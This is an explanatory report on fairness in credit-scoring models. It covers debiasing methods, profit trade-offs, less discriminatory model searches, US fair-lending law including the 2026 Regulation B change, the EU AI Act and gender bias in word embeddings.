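$$PI = \sum_{\hat{y},\,g} \Pr(\hat{y},g)\,\ln\frac{\Pr(\hat{y},g)}{\Pr(\hat{y})\Pr(g)}$$

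If both groups have the same approval rate, every logarithm is zero, and so is the penalty. For the example lender, which approves 80% of one group and 56% of the other, the penalty is about 0.034. The lender chooses $\eta$, and a larger value narrows the gap but increases prediction error.

Adversarial debiasing replaces the formula with a second model. In the method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, a predictor estimates the outcome while an adversary uses the predictor's output to guess the protected attribute. The two train together. At each step the adversary changes its weights to guess better, and the predictor changes its own weights $W$ in the direction that reduces

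$$L_P - \alpha L_A$$

where $L_P$ is the predictor's error, $L_A$ is the adversary's error and $\alpha$ sets how much the second counts. The predictor therefore improves by being accurate and also by giving the adversary little to work with. If the adversary sees only the score, this pushes towards demographic parity. If it also sees whether each person actually repaid, it already has whatever repayment reveals about group, and the predictor pays only for revealing more than that. The result moves towards equalized odds.

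Penalising the gap in decisions at one cutoff may do little to narrow the gap at another. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.7, while half of a second group scores 0.5 and half scores 0.9. The averages match, but a cutoff of 0.6 approves everyone in the first group and half of the second, and a cutoff of 0.8 approves no one in the first group and half of the second. Lenders use different cutoffs for different products and change them as the economy changes. *FINDR* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook, 2026) therefore penalises the distance between the groups' whole score distributions, comparing the lowest scores in one group with the lowest in the other, and so on up to the highest.

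### Adjusting the cutoffs afterwards

To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender picks a target true-positive rate, finds the cutoff that produces that rate in each group, and calculates the profit. It repeats this for other targets and keeps the most profitable one. Hardt and colleagues showed that the search is quick and that one fixed cutoff per group is enough.

Equalized odds is harder to meet because two rates must match across groups, and often no choice of one cutoff per group achieves this. The lender can solve this by using two cutoffs in a group, approving everyone above the upper one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and approving those in between with a fixed probability. This randomness can only make a group's predictions worse, so the better-predicted groups end up with error rates as bad as those of the worst-predicted group.

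Reject-option classification is cruder. If applicants' scores are too close to 0.5 to be informative, it approves those from the disadvantaged group and refuses the others.

### The FICO case study

Hardt and colleagues tested cutoff rules on 301,536 US credit scores (range 300 to 850) from 2003, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white consumers. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates, 82% of people did not default. They assume a lender breaks even at that rate, so a default costs it 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away a good borrower.

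| Rule | Cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | In each group, the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% do not default overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Separate scores that approve the same share of non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two scores per group, with chance in between | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Separate scores that approve the same share of everyone | 69.8% |

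The race-blind cutoff cost the lender almost no profit, but Black people who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not have defaulted. Demographic parity reversed that gap. To equalise approval rates, the lender has to lower the cutoff for groups with few high scores and raise it for groups with many, so it approves people in the first who will probably lose it money and refuses people in the second who probably would not. In each group, the equal-opportunity cutoff was between the profit-maximising and demographic-parity cutoffs, and equal opportunity cost less than a quarter as much profit as demographic parity. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people, and the lender cannot use that extra accuracy under equalized odds.

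A shared cutoff can also give one of two groups fewer loans even when both are equally likely to repay, for example if one group's scores are noisier. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt built an interactive example of this with simulated scores in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*. In their example, a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $700.

The profit figures are more useful for ranking the rules than for forecasting profits. The 18% default rate at a score of 620 counts defaults on any account a person holds. The chance of default on a new loan was about 2%, but Hardt and colleagues used the higher figure because it made the differences between the rules easier to see.

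They also argue that equal opportunity gives lenders a reason to improve their predictions. If a score predicts poorly for a small group, a profit-maximising lender can refuse most of its members. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve the same share of that group's good borrowers as of any other group's, so its poor predictions cost it money until it gets better data. But Fang and colleagues cite research which found that fairness requirements can reduce what a firm earns from a more accurate model, so that it invests less in accuracy and the protected group can end up worse off.

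### What the changes cost

In Alcarva's data, reweighing raised the adverse impact ratio to 0.85 but lowered AUC by 1.1 points, so the model ranked a defaulter above a repayer in about one more of every hundred defaulter-repayer pairs. Adversarial debiasing reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. This model was less accurate than the unadjusted neural network but more accurate than the unadjusted logistic regression, which had a ratio of 0.67. A lender using that logistic regression could have improved both accuracy and the adverse impact ratio by switching to the debiased model.

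Alcarva concludes that fairness costs little, but AUC is a poor measure of that cost. Kozodoi and colleagues ran eight methods on seven credit datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 applicants each, and compared applicants under 25 with older ones. The table gives the average change for five of the methods, relative to a model with no fairness adjustment. In the last two columns, a positive number means a narrower gap.

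| Method | AUC | Profit | Gap in approval rates | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | −3.2% | −23.0% | 66.0% | 61.2% |
| Prejudice remover | +0.4% | −4.3% | 11.5% | 9.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | −0.2% | −13.9% | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| Reject-option classification | −8.6% | −30.7% | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| Equalized-odds cutoffs | −16.2% | −59.7% | 25.8% | −11.1% |

Reweighing reduced the AUC by 3% and profit by 23%. The AUC averages over all possible cutoffs, while profit depends on applicants near the cutoff the lender uses. So Alcarva's 1.1-point drop in AUC could reduce a lender's profit by a little or a lot.

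The equalized-odds cutoffs did badly even on the gap they are meant to close, perhaps because cutoffs that equalise error rates for one set of applicants don't equalise them for another. Recalibrating the score separately in each group made both gaps much wider and cut profit by 27%.

Kozodoi and colleagues are nonetheless fairly optimistic, because a lender can combine methods and models and pick the best trade-off. They measured the gap in error rates as half the sum of the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates. They found that a lender could bring this below 0.2 by giving up an average of 4.9% of profit, whereas closing the gap completely cost more than 35%. But 0.2 is a lenient target, since the example lender, which refuses good borrowers in group B twice as often, already scores 0.15.

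Kozodoi and colleagues' profit figures can't be compared directly with those from the FICO study either. They assume that a default loses about 27 cents per euro lent on average, roughly what a repaid loan earns. When defaults lose that little, approving riskier applicants reduces profit less.

They found that the gap in approval rates and the gap in error rates had a rank correlation of 0.95 across the models, so reducing one usually reduced the other. In these data, the lender could narrow both gaps together, even though the impossibility theorems rule out closing several gaps exactly.

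### Many models with the same accuracy

All of these methods give something up on purpose. A lender may not need to, because many different models often predict equally well. This is known as model multiplicity. In the two-group example, the lender makes 120 good loans and 16 bad ones:

| | Group A (repay + default) | Group B (repay + default) | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 72 + 8 | 48 + 8 | 24 points |
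| Alternative | 70 + 6 | 50 + 10 | 16 points |

The alternative also makes 120 good loans and 16 bad ones, so the profit is the same whatever a default costs. The gap in approval rates falls by a third, but the gap in repayment among approved borrowers grows from 4 points to 9. Under US law, a model that serves the business equally well with a smaller disparity can be evidence that the original disparity was avoidable.

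#### How much room there is

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when such an alternative can exist. They measure a model's usefulness to the lender as $U = \text{TPR} - \lambda\,\text{FPR}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on bad loans. If group 1 has the higher base rate (BR), a model with no approval gap can match the current one exactly when the current one's usefulness is at most

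$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](\text{BR}_1 - \text{BR}_2)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of people who would repay and default. The two terms in the brackets correspond to the two ways to close the gap starting from perfect decisions: refusing some people in group 1 who would repay, or approving some in group 2 who would default. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the limit is 1 − (100/140 × 0.2) = 0.86. The lender's usefulness is 0.86 − 0.27 = 0.59, well below the limit. The lender would need a far more accurate model before the mathematics supported a claim that accuracy requires the gap.

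The theorem shows only that a suitable set of decisions exists. A model may not be able to find those decisions from the information on an application form, because the theorem allows any choice of whom to approve, including choices that depend on knowing who will repay.

Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. In practice this is a weak excuse for a lender, because an efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the smallest gap when the lender knows the population's true repayment probabilities. The harder problem is that real lenders don't know those probabilities.

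#### Whether the gain lasts

A smaller gap on past data proves very little about how a model will perform on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a rule that approves exactly the people in the old data who repaid, and everyone in the new data. It is perfectly accurate on the first set and has no gap on the second, but no bank could use it. More realistic models can fail the same way, because a flexible enough model can memorise the data. Developers guard against this by testing on data they set aside, but in a lawsuit both sides have already seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court could *reasonably project* to be at least as accurate with a significantly smaller gap, and they suggest being more suspicious of a complicated model than a simple one.

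They tested a basic search on two public datasets. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model by resampling the training data or changing the random starting point. They then drew up to 100 of these at a time, picked the one with the smallest approval gap on a second set of data, and measured that model's gap on a third. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, the gap shrank by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points compared with the average model. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, accuracy also improved. On the German Credit dataset, the only one about lending, no reduction was statistically significant. That dataset has just 1,000 people and the initial gap was tiny, so the test had little chance of detecting a reduction. The study's evidence for lasting gains therefore comes from predicting incomes.

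The model that looked fairest was often not the fairest on new data. For random forests on the Adult dataset, the search picked the fairest of 100 models only 30% to 37% of the time, and on German Credit it did about as well as choosing at random. A lender that searches honestly will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves to have a smaller gap, and Laufer and colleagues caution against punishing the lender for that.

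A search also has no natural stopping point, because the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a way for a lender to show that it has searched enough. Samad and colleagues suggest comparing different types of model before fine-tuning any one of them, which takes fewer resources. Some lenders already train thousands of candidates and choose the fairest whose performance is within 1–2%, according to interviews in *The Fair Lending Model* (2026).

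### What equal rates leave out

#### Loans that borrowers can't repay

Every measure so far counts an approval as good for the applicant, but a default damages the borrower's credit too. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this directly. A borrower's score rises by $c_+$ after repayment and changes by a negative amount $c_-$ after default, so for someone who repays with probability $\rho$ the expected change is

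$$\Delta = c_+\,\rho + c_-\,(1-\rho)$$

If repayment adds 50 points and default takes away 100, a loan helps on average only when $\rho$ is above two-thirds. Applied to the 100 people in group B, with no change for those the lender refuses, this gives:

| Loans to group B (repay + default) | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Now: 48 + 8 | +16 |
| Matching both of group A's error rates: 54 + 16 | +11 |
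| Matching group A's approval rate, best case: 60 + 20 | +10 |
| Approving everyone: 60 + 40 | −10 |

Both fairness rules give group B more loans and leave its average score lower than the current policy would. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm. If the average score falls outright, as in the last row, they call it active harm. They proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how scores are distributed. Neither rule is better in general. Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if its good borrowers were already more likely to be approved than the other group's good borrowers.

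In this model, a lender that only maximises profit does not cause active harm as long as it needs a higher chance of repayment to profit from a loan than the borrower needs to gain from it. A lender that requires a 91% chance of repayment will refuse many people with a chance between 67% and 91% who would have gained from a loan. Fairness rules help when they extend lending into that range, but do harm when they extend it below 67%. Lending below 67% is more likely when the disadvantaged group is small, because the lender then loses less by loosening its standard for that group than by tightening it for everyone else. Fairness rules have more room to help if the lender underestimates the group's ability to repay.

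Liu and colleagues suggest instead choosing the cutoff that raises the group's average score the most without costing the lender more than a set amount. This requires a reliable estimate of how a loan affects a borrower, which few lenders have. The model also assumes that a refusal is harmless and that a credit score fairly summarizes someone's welfare, and both assumptions are debatable.

The delay can also favour fairness. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adapts the same model to study how returning applicants affect the lender. Lending to someone just below the break-even point costs the lender almost nothing today. If they repay, they return with a higher score as a more profitable customer, and if they default, the lender can refuse them next time. So a slightly lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group reduces the lender's later losses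 if refused applicants cost the lender nothing and repayment raises a borrower's chance of repaying again. Consistent with this prediction, in data on Black and white consumers' credit scores, policies that put little weight on fairness were worse for both the lender and the disadvantaged group than some fairer policy.

That result covers small changes near the break-even point. It also assumes that borrowers return to the same lender, but those who improve could go to a competitor instead. If the fairness rule works partly by refusing more people in the advantaged group, the gain has to outweigh what the lender loses on that group. And if the lender's loss counts wrong decisions, it can fall without benefiting borrowers, because those who default become easier to classify.

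#### The effort to qualify next time

Approval and error rates don't measure how far refused applicants are from the approval boundary. Fang and colleagues found that refused women were further from it than refused men, and added a penalty for this difference to the model's training. In logistic regression, the least effort an applicant would need to get approved is their distance from the boundary, with harder changes counting for more, so the average for each group can be calculated during training.

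When the penalty treated each input as changing separately, it more than halved the gap in effort and changed the predictions only modestly. A second version accounted for changes that cause other changes, such as a rise in income that also lowers the applicant's ratio of debt to income. It cut the gap by over 90%, but predictions got noticeably worse and expected losses on the loans rose. The lender's risk-adjusted return fell under both versions but stayed positive. Both versions depend on accurate assumptions about which changes are hard, and getting an extra $200 of monthly income is much harder for some people than for others.

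#### Different reasons for the same decision

Hardt and colleagues show that comparing scores with outcomes can't reveal why a model treats groups differently. They construct two scenarios in which group, score and repayment are related in exactly the same way. In one, the most accurate score uses an input that merely indicates group, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which determines repayment directly and happens to differ between groups. Most people would judge the two scores differently, but any test that uses only group, score and repayment must produce the same result for both.

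Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, instead examine how the model uses its inputs. They pair each applicant with the most financially similar person from the other group who had the same outcome, because switching only the race on an application can produce a combination of race and neighbourhood that hardly exists. They then split each person's score into contributions from income, debt and other inputs, relative to a reference applicant, and compare these contributions within each pair.

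Income's measured contribution depends on which average is used as the reference. Suppose one applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and the matched applicant earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. If each is compared with their own group's average, income contributes in proportion to 10 for the first and 7 for the second, even if the model treats income identically. If both are compared with the first group's average, the contributions are in proportion to 10 and 12, which reflects the real difference of $2,000.

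Popoola and Sheppard tested models on simulated data, two standard benchmarks and US mortgage records. They found that models with fair outcomes still had substantial differences in reasoning, and that a training penalty reduced these differences with a modest loss of accuracy. They regard such differences as disparate treatment. That seems too strong for a model that isn't given the protected attribute, because two applicants with identical inputs would get identical reasons. Any difference has to come from the other inputs, and it could reflect a proxy for the protected attribute or just an imperfect match between the applicants.

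## Fair-lending law and testing inside lenders

Two US federal laws forbid discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other loans tied to a home. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers all credit, including credit cards, car loans and business loans. ECOA's protected attributes include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age.

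For decades, plaintiffs have brought claims of disparate treatment and disparate impact under both laws. In a disparate treatment claim, the plaintiff alleges that the lender used a protected attribute in its decision. In a disparate impact claim, the plaintiff challenges a neutral rule for its unjustified effect on one group and does not have to prove intent.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

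Suppose a refused applicant from group B sues the lender in the two-group example, which approves 80% of group A and 56% of group B. The applicant must first show that a particular practice, here the credit model, causes a disparity. The lender must then show that the model meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. If the lender succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the lender could meet the same need about as well with less disparity. The alternative model from the previous section, which was equally profitable and had a smaller approval gap, would be good evidence.

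The law therefore doesn't require lenders to close every gap. It also leaves the third step to the applicant, who has neither the model nor the data. Emily Black and other scholars argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that lenders themselves should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models. Because many equally accurate models usually exist, they say, a lender that never looked for a fairer one can't call its disparity necessary. They propose that the lender prove, in the second step, that it made a reasonable search before using the model.

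The lender is clearly better placed to search for less discriminatory models, since it can train many variants before an applicant's lawyer can obtain one. How much a search would find is less certain, because Laufer and colleagues saw no significant reduction in disparity on their only lending dataset. A duty to search would also mean little without some agreement on what counts as a reasonable search and how much accuracy a lender should be willing to lose, and lenders disagree widely on both.

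### What lenders test

*The Fair Lending Model* draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders look for discrimination. Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending team. These teams usually sort models by risk and give the most attention to those that approve or price loans.

The review starts with the model's inputs. Staff ask whether each one has an intuitive connection to repayment, then check how strongly it correlates with a protected attribute. Some lenders label inputs green if modellers may use them, yellow if they need more analysis and red if they are banned. Checking inputs one at a time can miss combinations of harmless-looking inputs that together reveal race.

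For the riskiest models, the team also compares results between groups. It may calculate the adverse impact ratio, which is 0.70 for the example lender, or the standardized mean difference:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{S}_B - \bar{S}_A}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{S}_A$ and $\bar{S}_B$ are the groups' average scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If the averages are 700 and 670 and the standard deviation is 60, the standardized difference is −0.5. This measure doesn't depend on a cutoff, so a lender can use it before choosing one, but equal averages don't guarantee equal approval rates.

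One lender used a different test, which compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate. The lender considered a model low-risk if its predictions did not widen the historical gap between groups. A model that predicted 20% defaults in group A and 40% in group B would pass if the historical gap was at least as large. Any calibrated model would also pass, even if an equally accurate model with a smaller approval gap existed. The test therefore can't settle the third step of a legal claim.

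Regulators never specified which fairness measure to use or what result was acceptable. Most testing covered only race and sex. One engineer said firms had little interest in the other protected attributes because regulators seemed satisfied with the existing testing.

### Inferring race from a name and address

Mortgage applicants may state their race, but other lenders rarely have this information. Many estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that regulators have accepted. BISG starts with the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname and updates it using the applicant's neighbourhood:

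$$\Pr(r \mid s, n) = \frac{\Pr(r \mid s)\,\Pr(n \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r' \mid s)\,\Pr(n \mid r')}$$

where $r$ is race, $s$ is surname and $n$ is neighbourhood. Suppose, to keep it to two groups, that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 10,000 Black people in the country and 4 in every 10,000 white people. The two products are in the ratio 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, or 0.6 to 1.6, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.6/2.2, or about 27%. The surname alone had suggested 60%.

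The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. Even when that assumption holds, the formula gives only a probability, and errors can hide a disparity. Suppose the example lender assigns each applicant to the more likely group and misclassifies 20% of each group, and the errors are unrelated to who gets a loan. The measured approval rates become 75% and 61%. The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, and the lender now passes the four-fifths rule.

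Errors related to income can have the opposite effect. If Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods are richer than other Black applicants and BISG labels them white, the measured gap may be larger than the real one.

### Searching for a fairer model

When a model fails the lender's test, the team usually looks for an alternative by removing one input, retraining the model and checking whether the gap between groups narrows without much loss of accuracy. It then puts that input back and removes the next. With 20 inputs, this "drop-one" search covers only 20 of over a million possible combinations. It also works badly when one proxy can substitute for another.

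Several interviewees considered drop-one outdated for machine-learning models. A few lenders instead run the large searches described in the previous section. One engineer's firm used a form of adversarial training and found it much more effective than drop-one.

The result also depends on how much accuracy the lender will give up, and many would give up almost none. One vendor described modellers who would reject an alternative with a KS of 0.49 because the current model had 0.50. KS (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) is the largest gap, across all score cutoffs, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who score below the cutoff. Another interviewee had heard modellers object to a change of 0.000001 in AUC, which is far too small to distinguish from chance in any realistic test. Some of the same firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it.

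Even when the team finds a good alternative, executives can reject it and accept the legal risk. The lender may write a memo for its regulator that lists the tests, the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting those alternatives. Some interviewees thought producing this memo had become the main purpose of the work. One lawyer's bank often skipped statistical testing for models built on ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change.

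### Keeping demographic data from the people who build models

Many lenders give demographic data only to a separate testing team, because they worry about disparate treatment claims if modellers use it. At some firms, modellers can't see the test results either. One engineer said modellers would learn that they had to change a model but wouldn't get the analysis they needed to work out how.

Lenders have found partial ways around this. One lender gives modellers a tool that estimates a model's bias without showing them anyone's race. It limits how often they can run the tool, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model could gradually work out the hidden information from the results. At other firms, modellers build the most accurate model they can, and the same team tests it for disparities only after it is finished.

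The separation helps explain why lenders seldom use the methods from the previous section that use protected attributes in training, such as reweighing. Some lenders are comfortable using demographic data to choose between finished models but not to train them. The researchers don't think the law forbids going further, but a lender that has passed its examinations with drop-one has little reason to test that view in court.

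### Why examinations mattered more than lawsuits

US financial regulators can send examiners into a lender without suspecting wrongdoing, and can tell it to fix any problems they find. Employment law relies mostly on people to complain of discrimination, which would work poorly for credit models because a refused applicant seldom knows how the lender treated anyone else.

Interviewees said these examinations drove their work much more than lawsuits did. One lawyer's firm searched for less discriminatory models and documented the searches mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. Some lenders in effect already had a duty to search, because they thought examiners expected it. A vendor who also worked with insurers saw no regular bias testing among them and said insurers would not do it unless required to.

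The study included no small lenders or state regulators, and people may describe their own compliance work too favorably. The study is good evidence of what motivated the testing, but it did not measure whether the testing narrowed gaps in lending.

Fair-lending enforcement that depends on examiners can change quickly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces ECOA against many lenders, announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

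### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Regulation B contains the detailed federal rules under ECOA. From 1977 it recognised disparate impact claims under what it called the "effects test". On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removes the test from 21 July 2026. According to the new text, ECOA does not provide for it. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

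Lenders still may not use a neutral input as a proxy if they design or apply it intending to favour or harm a group. A model that learns a proxy without anyone intending it seems to fall outside that ban.

#### The bureau's reasoning

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases its main argument on the wording of the law. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. The Court relied on a phrase that makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which refers to the result of an action. ECOA makes it illegal to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other attributes, and the CFPB finds no reference to results in that wording.

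The earlier rule was based on congressional reports. A 1976 Senate report said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and cited *Griggs*, the 1971 Supreme Court case that established disparate impact in employment law. The CFPB considers such reports too weak to outweigh the statute's text.

It also raises the concern that fear of disparate impact claims leads lenders to consider race when they write their policies, or to avoid new methods whose effects they can't predict. The interviews give this some support, since a few lenders used demographic data to choose between models, but more lenders kept that data away from modellers.

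#### The critics' reply

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that "on the basis of" does refer to results, because the Supreme Court used those words in *Griggs* to describe disparate impact. This argument is not decisive because, as the CFPB points out, the employment law in that case said "because of", and the Court used the two phrases without any apparent distinction.

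Critics have a better argument from another part of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. It forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" because of race. Like ECOA, it does not mention results, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained this holding and relied on an older case involving a similar clause that stood next to one mentioning results. ECOA has no such neighbouring clause, which is a real difference, but the wording of the two lending provisions is very close.

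Congress's later conduct also somewhat supports the critics. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) cites two failed bills, from 1995 and 1997, that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. But bills fail for many reasons, so this is weaker evidence than anything in the law itself.

### What remains for applicants

The rule changes how the CFPB applies ECOA, but courts decide what the law means. The Supreme Court has never ruled on disparate impact under ECOA. According to comments the CFPB received, one federal appeals court has held that the law allows disparate-impact claims, and two others have assumed so without deciding. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement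 Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether they will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026 the US housing department proposed to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but the department can't overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing these claims.

Applicants for credit cards, car loans and personal loans depend more on state law. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that New Jersey recently adopted regulations that expressly apply disparate impact to lending, and that authorities in Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois may also pursue such cases. A national lender may therefore have to keep testing its models, while borrowers in states with weaker laws have less protection.

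Accounts of how lenders will respond conflict. An anonymous commenter told the CFPB that banks' compliance programmes would barely change, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue. But two consultancies that test credit models, BLDS and SolasAI, say they have already lost work as lenders restructure. Their claim deserves some caution because they are suing alongside the National Fair Housing Alliance and must show harm to do so. It does fit the interviews, in which examinations mattered more than the risk of being sued.

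The plaintiffs in that lawsuit, filed in Washington on 27 May 2026, asked the court to strike down the rule but did not request a temporary block, so the rule took effect. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue into January 2027. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second challenge in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

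On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners to use in assessing banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the agency's expanded term for AI, according to EconoTimes' *OCC Issues Framework on Banks’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) reports that examiners should consider how a bank uses AI and how large and complex the bank is, but should not treat AI as a unique risk. The framework is not legally binding, though banks usually follow such guidance closely. The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

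### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except for systems that detect fraud. The company that develops such a system has to manage its risks, document it, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. It also has to examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them.

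A lender has to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so it doesn't settle which fairness measure to use.

The Act also allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Many US lenders keep such data from their modellers because they fear that using it would break the law.

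The Act as adopted applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

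## How word embeddings learn and reveal stereotypes

Word embeddings learn only from which words appear near each other, but those patterns contain a lot of information about society, such as which jobs people associate with women.

### From neighbouring words to vectors

The two best-known training methods are word2vec, from 2013, and GloVe, from 2014. Both slide a short window, often about ten words long, through billions of words of text. Each word gets one vector for its own meaning and a second, called a context vector, for its role as a neighbour of other words.

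The most common version of word2vec starts with vectors of random numbers. When it finds two words in the same window, such as "nurse" and "hospital", it adjusts their vectors slightly to raise their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It also pairs "nurse" with $k$ random words, such as "gravel", and lowers those dot products. GloVe first counts how often each word appears near every other word, then looks for vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of those counts, apart from an adjustment for each word.

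The two methods have similar results. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, build on an earlier proof that word2vec implicitly aims for

$$\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c} = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} - \log k$$

where $\vec{w}$ is a word's vector and $\vec{c}$ is a neighbour's context vector. The first term on the right is positive if the two words appear together more often than chance would predict.

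This formula explains how a stereotype becomes a direction. Subtracting the equation for "he" from the equation for "she" gives

$$\vec{w}\cdot(\vec{c}_{\text{she}} - \vec{c}_{\text{he}}) = \log\frac{p(w \mid \text{she})}{p(w \mid \text{he})}$$

Suppose "nurse" makes up 40 of every million words near "she" and 10 of every million near "he". The right-hand side is then log 4, or about 1.39. It is close to zero for "gravel", which is about equally common near both. A single difference vector therefore ranks the whole vocabulary by how much more common each word is near "she" than near "he". The ranking is approximate because a few hundred numbers per word can't reproduce every count exactly.

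This compression also gives similar vectors to words that have the same neighbours, even if those words rarely appear side by side. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention what is unusual. Counting word pairs would therefore link "nurse" with men, but the vector for "nurse" is closer to female words.

Shared neighbours can also strengthen a stereotype. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the gender associations in Wikipedia's text with those in a word2vec embedding of the same text. The average strength for 68 stereotyped words rose from 0.25 to 0.45, and the strength for "nurse" rose from 0.19 to 1.05. The average for 200 neutral words stayed at about 0.12. These figures depend on estimated constants, but an error in the constants would scale all the groups roughly equally, so it wouldn't explain why only some of them rose.

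### The gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, measured gender bias in a word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles. They scaled every vector to length 1, then subtracted one vector from the other in each of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John".

The ten differences do not point in exactly the same direction, partly because some of the words have other uses. "Man", for example, can be a verb or refer to people in general. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the direction that accounts for the most variation in the differences. One direction accounted for most of it, and they called this the gender direction, $g$. A word's bias is its projection $\vec{w}\cdot g$, which is positive for words that lean toward one gender,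 negative for words that lean toward the other, and zero for words that lean toward neither. Some debiasing methods remove this projection.

Projecting occupations onto just the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" placed homemaker, nurse and receptionist furthest towards "she", and maestro, skipper and protégé furthest towards "he". US crowdworkers rated how stereotyped each occupation was, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the projections. The projections also had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those from a GloVe embedding of web pages, so the bias isn't specific to news writing or word2vec.

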